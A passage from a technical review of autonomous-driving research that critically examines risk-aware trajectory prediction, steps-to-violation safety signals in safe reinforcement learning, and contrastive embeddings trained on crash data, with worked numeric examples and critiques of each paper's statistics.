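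- An auxiliary output predicts how the risk will develop. A term in the training loss compares this prediction with the risk computed from the recorded future.

In the paper's examples, the model predicts the trajectory of the vehicle in danger. In our cut-in example, it would predict how the driver behind reacts to the car moving in.

Public driving logs contain too few emergencies to train such a model, so the researchers recorded their own in the simulator CARLA. Twelve volunteers drove a full vehicle cab on a moving platform, though one withdrew because of motion sickness. Periodically, a program picked the surrounding vehicle that posed the highest risk and made it brake suddenly or change lanes recklessly. This produced 2,088 events, and 1,879 remained after the researchers removed anomalies. Of these, 60% were cut-ins and 38% ended in a collision. The paper describes no split by driver,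 so the test events may come from people whose driving habits were already in the training data.

### Smaller errors, and slightly fewer missed collisions

The researchers retrained MTR and other existing models on the same data. The table compares MTR with the risk-aware model that has three risk levels, grouping the events by when the collision happened:

| Outcome | Events in the dataset | minADE, MTR | minADE, risk-aware model |
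|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 1,162 | 0.888 m | 0.752 m |
| Collision within 1 s | 264 | 0.123 m | 0.101 m |
| Collision within 2 s | 252 | 0.593 m | 0.470 m |
| Collision within 5 s | 201 | 1.940 m | 1.757 m |

The error is 15% lower than MTR's in scenes without a collision and 9% lower in those with the latest collisions. The last group presumably contains only collisions after the first two seconds, since the event counts add up to the full dataset. The errors in the second row are small because little can change within a second. Even a formula that assumes constant speed has an error of 0.124 m there.

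The paper opens by reporting that MTR's minFDE is five times as large in dangerous scenes as in Waymo's normal traffic. The two figures come from different data, and the one for dangerous scenes covers only the hardest of these groups, the last row of the table, which contains 11% of the events. In the most common group, events without a collision, MTR's minFDE was 2.17 m, about twice the figure for normal traffic. Dangerous scenes are probably still harder to predict, but a fivefold increase overstates the difference.

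A forecast can have a small displacement error and still fail to predict a crash, so Wang and colleagues introduced the collision miss rate, the share of scenes ending in a collision in which none of the six predicted trajectories hits another vehicle. The rate was 0.103 for MTR and 0.077 for the risk-aware model. Nearly all the published rates are whole multiples of 1/194, so these two probably represent 20 and 15 misses among 194 collisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The result also depends on the weight given to the risk prediction loss, which was 0.3 for the model that scored 0.077. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.03, the rates were 0.093, 0.098 and 0.113, the last of which is worse than MTR's.

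Like other best-of-six scores, the miss rate does not penalize false alarms. A model that includes one crash in every forecast would never miss. The researchers therefore also used the predicted trajectories to estimate the probability of a collision. The estimate averaged 79% in scenes that ended in a collision and 28% in the others, so the model clearly distinguishes the two, but with many false alarms. They give no such estimate for MTR.

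To see what each component contributes, they added the three to MTR one after another, using four risk levels:

| Model | minADE, no collision | minADE, collision within 5 s | Collision miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.888 m | 1.940 m | 0.103 |
| + risk input to the encoder | 0.843 m | 1.990 m | 0.113 |
| + risk levels in the decoder | 0.784 m | 1.842 m | 0.098 |
| + risk prediction | 0.760 m | 1.891 m | 0.093 |

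Adding only the risk input made forecasts more accurate when no collision followed, but it did not help the model predict collisions. The miss rate rose slightly, as did the error for the latest collisions. This would be expected if the encoder could already infer most of the risk from positions and speeds. The miss rate fell below MTR's only when the decoder was also made to generate trajectories for every risk level. But the differences in the last column again correspond to only a handful of scenes, and because the components were added in only one order, we cannot tell whether generating trajectories for every risk level would help without the risk input.

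### What a vector labelled "risk" contains

An analyst can read three quantities in this model: the input risk, the risk level of each draft trajectory, and the predicted risk in the output. The analyst can check the predicted risk against what happened later.

Crashes also become more common as the requested risk level rises. In the model with three levels, 39% of the trajectories drafted for the lowest level crashed, 47% for the middle one and 52% for the highest. The numbers attached to the levels are less reliable. Level 999 is supposed to mean a collision, yet almost half of its trajectories avoid one, and their maximum risk was only 615. At the lowest level, 300, the maximum risk was 528, so an analyst who asks for a trajectory with a risk of 300 will usually get one with a higher risk.

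It is much less clear what the encoder's "risk" vectors contain. Take the vector *r* for the risk that the cutting-in car poses, the vector *a* for that car's motion and the vector *m* for a lane line. A single attention layer might turn *r* into

$$r' = r + 0.5\,Vr + 0.3\,Va + 0.2\,Vm$$

where *V* is a matrix that the network learns. Half the weight in what the layer adds falls on the motion and map vectors. After six such layers, the model sorts the vectors back into agent, map and risk features according to where each one started, and passes them to separate parts of the decoder. A vector from the risk group can therefore also contain lane curvature or the other car's speed, and a vector from the agent group can contain risk. The auxiliary loss encourages the decoder's features to contain future risk somewhere, but it acts on an output, so the argument about invertible maps applies to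 it as well.

Wang and colleagues reported no test of what these vectors contain. One could train linear probes for the risk number and for lane curvature on all three groups. If the probes recovered curvature about as well from the risk vectors as from the map vectors, "risk" would be a misleading name for them. Swapping the risk vectors of two scenes would show whether the trajectories depend on them.

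The same doubt applies to a later predictor, *STRAP* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2025), which also feeds a risk field into its decoder. Its loss gives prediction errors more weight when other vehicles are dangerously close in space or time, so unlike MTR's loss, it takes danger into account. NYU's project description, *Risk-informed vehicle trajectory prediction for autonomous driving*, calls the predictions "interpretable". That word fits the risk field, but the decoder merges the field with learned features that aren't interpretable.

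### Counting the steps to the next violation

How dangerous a scene is depends partly on what the policy will do next. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, therefore estimate danger from the policy's own experience. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. In safe reinforcement learning, collisions and other violations also have a cost, and the policy must maximize reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold.

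Their first experiment shows why an explicit safety signal might help even when it adds no new information. An agent has to cross an island on a grid without stepping into water. It receives an image of the whole grid, so it can in principle work out its distance from the water. But early penalties led a standard deep Q-network to assign low values to every cell, and the agent moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. With the distance to the nearest water as an extra input, the network assigned low values to cells at the water's edge and high values to safer ones, and the agent learned to reach the goal.

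In driving, nobody supplies such a distance, so a second network, the steps-to-cost model, has to learn a substitute. For each state, it predicts how many steps remain until the next violation. The labels come from past drives. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, spell out the procedure, which goes through each drive backwards. Suppose a drive has eight steps, with a collision at step 5. To keep the example short, we look at most 6 steps ahead and group the counts in bins of two:

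| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to violation | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bin | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Steps 6 and 7 have no violation after them, so they get the maximum count of 6. Bin 2 contains every count of four or more, so a state five steps before a crash gets the same label as one with no crash ahead. The real study used a horizon of 60 steps, again with bins of two, which gives 30 bins.

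The model outputs one probability per bin. For step 3 it might output 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The correct bin is the middle one, so the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The policy receives these three numbers along with its usual observations. When the observations are camera images, Mani and colleagues attach the numbers to the encoder's output, so part of the latent has a known meaning by design. Because the steps-to-cost model works from the raw image, it may also keep a difference between images that the encoder has dropped (the section on safety filters covers separate safety encoders).

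Each number has a plain meaning, and the bins run in order from an immediate violation to none within the prediction horizon. But that meaning depends on the policy that is driving. A cut-in at 12 m gets a high count if the policy usually brakes in time and a low one if it does not. Mani and colleagues train on recent drives and discard the oldest, because the labels from all past drives would describe policies that differ too much from the current one. Training only on the current policy's drives would require many more of them, including dangerous ones. They acknowledge that a car at the start of a long single-lane track that ends in danger is rated safe, because the violation is too many steps away. They also acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish a scratch from a fatal crash.

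The signal helped most when danger was hardest to detect from the observations. In a simulated navigation task, the average return (total reward) rose from 6.45 to 11.63 with lidar and from 2.54 to 8.13 with colour images. Like the island experiment, this suggests that the steps-to-cost model makes it easier for the policy to recognize danger.

### Five algorithms on Waymo and nuPlan scenes

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested the idea in December 2025 by replaying recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's dataset and nuPlan in the simulator MetaDrive, with background vehicles that react to the ego vehicle. For each dataset, they used 5,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for validation. The policy observes 120 lidar-like distances, 12 distances to the road's edge, the ego vehicle's state and ten waypoints, and it chooses acceleration and steering. It loses 2 points for every step in which the ego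 vehicle collides or is off the road.

They trained five safe reinforcement learning algorithms with and without the steps-to-cost model. Success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination:

| Algorithm | Waymo, cost | Waymo, success | nuPlan, cost | nuPlan, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
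| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 0.52 → 0.71 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 0.92 → 0.74 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 0.78 → 0.85 |

Cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons and success rose in six, but both improved in only four. Only P3O improved both measures on both datasets. The worst result for safety was TRPO-PID on nuPlan, where the cost more than doubled. Yet the car reached its destination more often, and the share of scenes in which it left the road fell from 48% to 20%. Since only collisions and leaving the road add to the cost, most of the increase probably comes from collisions.

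The statistical tests support these results less strongly than the paper's wording suggests. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared each pair of agents on the same 1,000 scenes, which can show that these particular agents differ. Whether another training run would produce the same difference depends on the random seed, and they used only four seeds. They also didn't correct for running many tests. They report large effect sizes, such as 0.85 for the success of PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo's scenes. But success rose from 0.81 to 0.90, and for a rise of that size their formula gives at most about 0.3 over all 1,000 scenes. The 0.85 makes sense only if they calculated it from just the scenes whose outcome changed.

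A further experiment comes closer to testing whether the policy uses the signal. When the researchers added random noise to the lidar distances, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10, even at fairly low noise levels. With the steps-to-cost model, it stayed below 3 at every level tested. They suggest that the safety numbers stabilize the policy. This is plausible, but the two policies came from separate training runs and may differ in other ways. A more direct test would keep the observations fixed, change the safety input from "no violation in sight" to "violation within two steps", and check whether the car brakes. Neither this study nor the original reports one.

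### Why the same signal can raise or lower the cost

All five algorithms are designed to keep the cost below a threshold rather than to minimize it. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, subtracts the cost times a multiplier from the reward, and raises the multiplier while the cost is above the threshold. TRPO-PID works in much the same way but sets the multiplier with a feedback controller. A better safety signal can make the policy more careful or less careful, depending on the size of the multiplier.

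Suppose a policy often meets wide and narrow gaps that it can't tell apart. Both are equally common, and driving on leads to a crash in 10% of the wide gaps and 60% of the narrow ones. Braking always prevents the crash, but driving on earns 5 more points of reward. A crash carries a penalty of 2 points, which is scaled by a multiplier. The policy will drive on if 5 is more than the multiplier times 2 times the chance of a crash. Without a safety signal, that chance is 35% for every gap. With an accurate signal, it is 10% for wide gaps and 60% for narrow ones.

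| Multiplier | Without the signal | With the signal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | always brakes | drives on in wide gaps only | 0 → 0.1 |
| 6 | always drives on | drives on in wide gaps only | 0.7 → 0.1 |

With a multiplier of 10, the policy was overcautious without the signal. Adding the signal lets it take the wide gaps, so it makes more progress but has a few more crashes. With a multiplier of 6, the policy was reckless without the signal, and adding it keeps the policy from taking the narrow gaps. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID resembles the first case because success and cost both rose, while PPO-Lagrangian resembles the second because both fell.

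This cannot explain why OnCRPO's cost rose and its success fell on nuPlan. OnCRPO alternates between updates that raise the reward and updates that lower the cost. In principle, a policy could ignore an unhelpful input and do no worse than before, so the problem probably lies in training. The steps-to-cost model keeps learning while the policy learns, so the same scene can produce different safety numbers at different points in training. Mani and colleagues found that frequent updates to the model badly destabilized algorithms that change the policy at every step. OnCRPO doesn't change its policy that often, but a milder form of the problem could affect it too. Keswani and Bhattacharyya also used the same training configuration for all five algorithms, and it may have suited some better than others.

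The effect depends on the training scenes as well as the algorithm. When the researchers trained TRPO-PID on Waymo's scenes and tested it on nuPlan without further training, the steps-to-cost model reduced its cost from 9.70 to 3.25. The worst result above came from the same algorithm and test set, but with different training scenes.

A safety signal may repeat what some algorithms already estimate. CPO, for example, has a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, and uses its predictions to keep each update within the constraint. CPO did not improve when Mani and colleagues replaced the distribution over steps with a single probability of failure under the current policy. They attribute this to the critic already capturing that probability. The full distribution did help, raising CPO's success rate from 0.09 to 0.47 in their own driving test, which also used MetaDrive.

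On Waymo's scenes, by contrast, CPO's success rate fell from 0.88 to 0.82. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that the signal and CPO's strict limits on each update together make the policy too cautious in complex traffic. The policy's initial success rate may matter just as much. A policy that reaches its destination in 9% of drives has probably not learned to recognize danger well enough to make progress, so the signal can help it a lot. One that already succeeds in 88% of drives has much less room to improve, and extra caution can easily lower its success rate by more than the signal raises it.

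## An embedding trained to separate safe from unsafe behaviour

Giving a model a risk number as an input leaves the network free to arrange its latent in any way that lowers the loss. Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG), which Stoler and colleagues propose as an alternative, constrains the latent itself. Training pulls behaviours with the same safety label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The result is an embedding in which the distance between two behaviours is meant to reflect whether they share a safety label.

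RCG creates dangerous training scenes by changing what one vehicle, the adversary, does in a recorded scene. Two earlier tools, CAT and SEAL, generate possible trajectories for the adversary and choose one by hand-written criteria, such as how close it comes to the ego vehicle. Stoler and colleagues consider the resulting adversaries too aggressive to be realistic. RCG instead chooses the trajectory that most resembles known unsafe behaviour, so it needs a way to measure resemblance.

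### Labels from a comparison with a passive driver

The training labels come from a risk score that Stoler, Navarro and colleagues introduced in *SafeShift* (2023) to find risky moments in ordinary driving logs. The score combines measures of one road user's motion, such as speed, acceleration and jerk, with measures for each pair of road users, such as time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash. It uses the inverse of any measure for which a low value means danger, such as time to collision. The score is a weighted sum, over all measures and pairs, of the highest value each measure reaches along the trajectory.

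RCG computes this score twice for every driver, once for the recorded trajectory and once for an imagined one in which the driver carries on in the same lane at constant speed. The label depends on the difference:

$$d = \text{score}_{\text{observed}} - \text{score}_{\text{passive}}$$

The behaviour is "safe" if *d* is below −δ, "unsafe" if it is above δ, and "neutral" in between.

We can compute a label for the cut-in scene with a simplified score that adds only the inverse of the time to collision, with a weight of 1, and the braking needed, with a weight of 0.5. These weights and a δ of 0.2 are invented for the example. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, and the other car moves in 12 m ahead at 16 m/s. The gap closes at 4 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 s and its inverse is 0.33. The braking needed is 4²/(2 × 12), or 0.67 m/s². The score is 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.67. If the ego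 driver brakes hard at once, the score never rises above this value.

If the other car had stayed in its own empty lane, its score would have been 0. The difference is +0.67, so the cut-in is unsafe. The ego driver's passive alternative is to keep going at 20 m/s. After two seconds the gap would be 4 m and the score 2, and the score would keep rising until the cars touched, so braking is safe.

Now put a lorry in the other car's lane, 18 m ahead of it and travelling at 10 m/s:

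| Driver | Observed score | Passive score | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in, empty lane ahead | 0.67 | 0 | +0.67 | unsafe |
| Ego driver, who brakes | 0.67 | above 2 | below −1.33 | safe |
| Cutting in, slow lorry ahead | 1.50 | above 2.5 | below −1.00 | safe |

With the lorry there, carrying on passively would have ended in a collision, so the same cut-in now counts as safe, although the ego driver has to brake just as hard. The formula does not account for the other driver's option of braking behind the lorry. It also labels any driver who does carry on passively "neutral", even if they drive into a queue of stationary cars, because the observed and passive scores are then the same.

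Stoler and colleagues set δ so that the three classes are about equally large, so roughly a third of the behaviours in Waymo's everyday driving are labelled "unsafe", though hardly any of them led to a crash. "Unsafe" here means riskier than doing nothing, according to this score. The underlying score does seem to pick out tense scenes. In the SafeShift study, the recorded trajectories had a collision rate of 0.017 in the highest-scoring fifth of the scenes and 0.005 in the validation scenes taken from the rest. But the score is itself partly based on collisions, so this check is partly circular.

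### A changed MTR encoder and a projection to 16 numbers

RCG's encoder is the same as MTR's, except that it receives each road user's whole trajectory instead of only the past, and it receives no map. The decoder reconstructs the trajectory from the latent. Because the encoder's input includes the future trajectory, the latent describes a completed manoeuvre and cannot serve as a forecast.

Stoler and colleagues left out the map because crash videos don't provide a reliable one. Without lanes or traffic lights, the latent cannot contain all the information relevant to safety. If all the trajectories are the same, a car that crosses a junction at 15 m/s gets the same latent whether the light is green or red. The formula behind the labels does use lanes, so the encoder lacks some of the information that determines a label.

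A further layer projects the encoder's output, *z*, from 256 numbers to 16 and scales the result to length 1. The contrastive losses act on this 16-number vector, *v*, while the decoder uses *z*. This keeps the separation of safety classes from directly disturbing the features the decoder needs.

### The two contrastive losses

The first loss compares individual behaviours. For a batch of behaviours it is

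$$L_{\text{inst}} = \sum_{i} \operatorname{mean}_{j}\left(-\log \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} w_{ik}}\right), \qquad w_{ij} = e^{v_i \cdot v_j/\tau}$$

where *i* and *k* run over the whole batch and *j* runs over the other behaviours with the same label as *i*. Because all vectors have length 1, the product *v*<sub>i</sub>·*v*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ, which is 0.05 here, controls how much small differences count. Suppose an unsafe behaviour has a similarity of 0.8 to another unsafe one and 0.6 to a safe one. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by 0.05 gives 4, so the unsafe neighbour gets e⁴, or about 55 times, the weight of the safe one. If these were the only two terms in the denominator, the loss would be 0.02. With the two similarities swapped, it would be 4.02.

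The second loss compares each behaviour with three prototypes, the average vectors of the safe, neutral and unsafe classes:

$$L_{\text{proto}} = \sum_{i} -\log \frac{u_{i,\text{own}}}{u_{i,\text{safe}} + u_{i,\text{neutral}} + u_{i,\text{unsafe}}}, \qquad u_{i,k} = e^{v_i \cdot c_k/\phi_k}$$

Here *c*<sub>k</sub> is the prototype of class *k*, and "own" refers to the class of behaviour *i*. The number φ acts as the temperature and is larger for a class whose members are more scattered. It equals the members' average distance from the prototype divided by log(*N* + 10), where *N* is the number of members. With 3,000 members at an average distance of 0.8, φ is about 0.1. With this φ, a behaviour that has similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 to the safe, neutral and unsafe prototypes has a loss of 0.13 if labelled "unsafe" and 2.13 if labelled "neutral".

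The full training loss is the reconstruction loss plus ten times the sum of the two contrastive losses. Because the contrastive losses depend on the latent itself, most invertible maps of *v* would change them, so they remove most of the freedom that collision penalties leave. The exception is rotation, since rotating all the vectors and prototypes together leaves every product in the two formulas unchanged. Contrastive training can therefore make distances between latents meaningful, but it cannot give each of the 16 numbers a meaning of its own.

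Both formulas also treat the three labels as unrelated categories, so the embedding need not place "neutral" between "safe" and "unsafe", or rank behaviours by how dangerous they are. Training pulls together the embeddings of a cut-in that barely counts as unsafe and one that causes a pile-up, because both are labelled "unsafe".

### Fine-tuning on 144 crashes

The method's crash data come from TADS, a collection of surveillance videos of road accidents. Stoler and colleagues ran about 1,000 videos through existing vision models that detect and track road users and estimate their distance from the camera. They then fitted three-dimensional boxes around the road users and smoothed them. They manually removed videos in which the tracking was poor, the collision was unavoidable or too little happened before it. This left 144 scenarios with 385 trajectories of road users involved in the accidents.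 The paper gives no error figures for these trajectories. Depth estimated from a single camera can easily be wrong by more than the gap that separates a near miss from a collision.

For these trajectories, people assigned the labels. They judged how each road user's behaviour had affected the danger, and they could label more than one manoeuvre per road user:

| Manoeuvre | Safe | Neutral | Unsafe |
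|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 83 |
| Braking | 142 | 7 | 14 |
| Swerving | 86 | 5 | 20 |
| Speeding up or reversing | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In 83 of the 117 unsafe cases, the road user did nothing, as in the paper's example of a cyclist who fails to react to an approaching car. The formula used on Waymo's data would usually label such behaviour neutral, because the observed trajectory and the passive one hardly differ. The two training stages therefore use conflicting labels for what may be the most important kind of unsafe behaviour, a driver who doesn't react. I trust the human labels more, but there are very few of them.

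Retraining the whole network on so few examples made it memorize them, so Stoler and colleagues froze it and trained only an adapter, which adds a correction to the projection:

$$v = \text{normalize}\big(\text{FC}(z) + BAz\big)$$

FC is the original projection, and *A* and *B* are small matrices with a total of 4,352 adjustable numbers. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter initially leaves the projection unchanged. At this size, the adapter can turn the projection into any other linear map from 256 numbers to 16. Fine-tuning can therefore change what information the projection extracts from *z*, but it cannot recover information that the frozen encoder has discarded.

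### A small gain in probe accuracy

Stoler and colleagues tested the embedding on Waymo scenes that they had held out from training. A linear probe had to recover the three labels from *v*, and two further measures described how the embedding clusters:

| Training | Probe accuracy | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 44.1% | 0.177 | 1.768 |
| Crash fine-tuning only | 43.6% | 0.171 | 1.734 |
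| Contrastive pre-training only | 46.5% | 0.189 | 1.624 |
| Both | 46.8% | 0.198 | 1.278 |

With three classes of roughly equal size, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Training with reconstruction alone scores 11 points above that, and the full method adds less than 3 more. Even after training designed to separate these labels, the probe misclassifies more than half of the behaviours. Nearly all of the full method's gain over reconstruction comes from the contrastive pre-training. Fine-tuning adds 0.3 points, which may be noise, because the results are averages over three training runs and the paper doesn't report their spread.

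The contrastive losses may have helped even less than the small gain suggests. The decoder works from *z*, so the reconstruction loss does not train the projection layer. The 44.1% may therefore come from a random projection to 16 numbers, and a probe on all 256 might do better.

The low accuracy has several possible causes. The encoder does not have the lanes that the formula uses, and many behaviours must lie close to the thresholds ±δ, where a tiny change in the score changes the label. The label also depends on a difference between two sums of maxima, which a linear rule may not capture even if *z* contains everything needed to compute it.

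The other two measures need more care. The silhouette score compares a behaviour's average distance *a* to the members of its own cluster with its average distance *b* to those of the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1.0, the score is 0.2. The full method reaches about this value, so its clusters are not very distinct.

For each pair of clusters, the Davies–Bouldin index adds their average spreads and divides the sum by the distance between their centres. It then averages each cluster's highest ratio, so lower is better. If the members of every cluster lie 0.5 from its centre on average, the fall from 1.768 to 1.278 is a clear improvement, because it means that the centres of neighbouring clusters are 0.78 apart instead of 0.57.

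Stoler and colleagues computed both measures on groups that k-means, a clustering algorithm, had found *within* each safety class. The measures therefore show how distinct, say, four kinds of unsafe behaviour are from one another, not how well the embedding separates safe from unsafe behaviour. Both could improve even if the safe and unsafe classes overlapped completely.

### What a UMAP picture cannot prove

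Stoler and colleagues also plot the embedding with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours close together. Each dot is one behaviour, coloured by its label. After training on reconstruction alone, the colours are mixed. After contrastive pre-training, they form rough regions, and after fine-tuning, smaller clusters appear within these regions. They conclude that distance in the embedding reflects behavioural risk.

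A UMAP picture is weak evidence that the embedding separates the labels. A two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances among points in 16 dimensions, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them may reveal little about the original space. The picture also depends on a random starting point and on settings such as the number of neighbours, and it can show clusters in data that have none. In this case, the probe's score of 46.8% rules out a clean linear separation of the three labels.

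A curved boundary might still separate safe and unsafe behaviours better. One could check this by giving each held-out behaviour the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding and counting how often that label is right. This test would suit RCG particularly well because RCG relies on nearest neighbours, but the paper does not report it.

### Choosing adversaries with the embedding

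To alter a scene, RCG takes 32 possible trajectories for the adversary from an existing forecasting model and keeps the six closest to the ego vehicle's paths in up to five earlier attempts at the scene. It inserts each of the six into the scene, computes the embedding, and measures its average distance to the nearest known unsafe behaviours (8 of them when used with SEAL, 15 with CAT). RCG gives the adversary the trajectory with the smallest average distance. The known unsafe behaviours appear to come from the ordinary driving logs. If so, the crash videos influence the choice only through the adapter.

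The driving policy never receives the embedding. It learns in MetaDrive from simulated lidar, its navigation goals and its own position. RCG does not alter the policy's own latent representation, so the embedding does not help an analyst find where the policy represents danger. Stoler and colleagues suggest that a later system could use the distance to "safe" behaviours to choose the ego vehicle's manoeuvres. Such a system would first have to forecast everyone's movements, because the encoder needs complete trajectories.

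They trained policies on 400 altered Waymo scenes and tested them on recorded scenes and on scenes altered by five different methods. The averages over all seven test sets are:

| Adversaries in training | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

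RCG raises the success rate by 3.6 percentage points with CAT and by 3.0 with SEAL. The paper's headline figure of 9.2% is the average relative gain over the 14 pairs of results. Crash rates hardly change, and most of the gain comes from staying on the road, which is odd for a method built around collisions.

The first row of the table suggests an explanation. Training against CAT's adversaries leads to 10 points fewer crashes than training without adversaries, but the policy leaves the road 10 points more often, presumably because it learns to swerve too readily. RCG's adversaries are milder. Averaged over all the tested policies, the ego vehicle succeeded in 39% of the scenes altered by RCG, against 32% for CAT alone and 33% for SEAL alone. RCG's adversaries also produce more near misses and glancing contacts, so training against them is less likely to make the policy overreact.

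On recorded scenes, the evidence for a benefit is weak. Success in the ordinary scenes rose from 50.5% to 52.2% with CAT and from 54.5% to 55.5% with SEAL, but the standard deviations over four training runs were between 3.6 and 6.4 points. In the harder recorded scenes, success rose from 29.5% to 33.2% with CAT and stayed at 36.5% with SEAL. RCG did at least as well as the original method in all 14 comparisons, but these are not fully independent because the same few policies were used in all seven tests. The gain remains when the two test sets with RCG's own adversaries are excluded, at 3.8 points with CAT and 2.8 with SEAL.

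### A useful distance despite a weak probe

Milder adversaries might help however one chooses them, in which case the embedding would deserve little credit. The best evidence against this comes from an experiment in which Stoler and colleagues left out parts of the embedding's training and used the result to choose SEAL's adversaries:

| Training of the embedding | Probe accuracy | Driving success |
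|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 44.1% | 33.9% |
| Crash fine-tuning only | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Contrastive pre-training only | 46.5% | 38.4% |
| Both | 46.8% | 42.8% |

SEAL's own criteria give a success rate of 39.8%. Replacing them with distances in an embedding trained only on reconstruction gives a worse result, and only the embedding with both kinds of safety training does better than SEAL. The 8.9-point difference between the first and last rows is large compared with the other effects in the paper and suggests that the safety labels make the distances more useful.

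Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the embedding is for driving. Crash fine-tuning alone slightly lowers probe accuracy but raises driving success by more than 5 points. One reason may be that the probe tests agreement with the formula, while fine-tuning follows the human labels, which differ from the formula in how they treat a failure to react. A distance measure can also be too crude for the probe but good enough for RCG. The probe has to sort behaviours from thousands of unrelated scenes, while RCG only has to rank six trajectories of the same car in the same scene, so whatever the six have in common, such as traffic density, matters much less.

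For the same reason, the driving results cannot show that the embedding orders situations from different scenes by how dangerous they are. An analyst searching a log for dangerous situations would need that ordering.

### FEND and TrACT: rare trajectories instead of dangerous ones

RCG takes its contrastive losses from earlier work on rare trajectories, which forecasting models predict badly. *FEND* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) groups trajectories by shape. A small network compresses each trajectory, past and future together, and k-means clusters the compressed versions. Contrastive training then pulls the forecasting model's latents together within each cluster, and a second network adjusts the decoder's weights for each input.

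On the pedestrian datasets ETH and UCY, FEND reduced the minFDE for the hardest 1% of cases from 2.54 m to 2.13 m without changing the overall average of 0.32 m. Contrastive training on clusters of past trajectories alone reduced the error on the hardest cases only to 2.41 m. Including future trajectories in the clustering reduced it to 2.23 m, and adding the adjustable decoder reduced it to 2.13 m.

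*TrACT* (Zhang, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2024) groups cases by how the model's error on them changes during training. The model predicts "easy" cases well throughout and hardly improves on "hard" ones. Its predictions for "trained" cases start badly and end well, while those for "confusing" cases fluctuate and end badly. The latents of each group form one cluster. On nuScenes, TrACT reduced the minFDE for the hardest 1% of cases from 4.43 m to 2.65 m, and the share of these cases with a predicted point off the road from 6.5% to 4.0%.

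Another result in the same paper suggests that the contrastive loss plays a smaller role. Zhang and colleagues also trained the original model, without any contrastive loss, after removing 20% of the data, all of it easy cases. The error for the hardest 1% fell to 3.10 m, which is three quarters of TrACT's improvement. Part of both gains may be regression to the mean, because the hardest 1% are the cases on which the original model did worst, so almost any other model would do better on them. TrACT's lead over the simpler method, 2.65 m against 3.10 m, is less susceptible to this problem.

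The starting point of 4.43 m is also uncertain, because the FEND paper reports 3.09 m for the same model and dataset, a figure Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce. FEND's published result of 2.50 m is slightly better than TrACT's.

Neither TrACT nor FEND organizes the latent space by danger, although both papers describe the rare cases as critical for safety. A car turning in an unusual roundabout is hard to predict but may not endanger anyone. A car approaching a stationary queue at constant speed is easy to predict, so TrACT would probably group it with harmless traffic, and FEND would group it with other straight trajectories. RCG's labels are flawed, but they do depend on other road users and how close they come.

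### Later attempts to organize latents by risk

Several later systems derive risk from other sources. *LSRE* (2025) transfers the judgements of a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, into the latent space of a network that predicts how a scene will develop. *RiskWorld* (2026) predicts the future latents of individual objects to identify which road user poses the risk.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, build a separate latent space for crash data by training a variational autoencoder only on risky moments. Each moment is described by seven numbers: the other vehicle's relative position (two numbers), the sine and cosine of its relative heading, its relative speed, and the speeds of both vehicles. This keeps ordinary driving, which is far more common than crashes, from dominating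 the latent space. But without safe examples, the encoder cannot learn what separates risky moments from safe ones, so distances in this space can at best distinguish one kind of danger from another.

A more direct answer to RCG's problem with unordered classes is to train on comparisons. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that nobody can say exactly how risky a spot on the road is, but that rules can often say which of two spots is riskier. Their rules rank places where the ego vehicle and another road user would be at the same time above places that both would pass at different times. Places that only another road user will occupy come last. For a pair of places with predicted risks *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the first of which should be riskier, the loss is

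$$L = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

With a margin γ of 1, predictions of 0.4 and 0.7 are in the wrong order and give a loss of 1.3. Predictions of 1.9 and 0.7 give a loss of zero, as do 19 and 7, because the loss is zero whenever the first prediction exceeds the second by at least γ.

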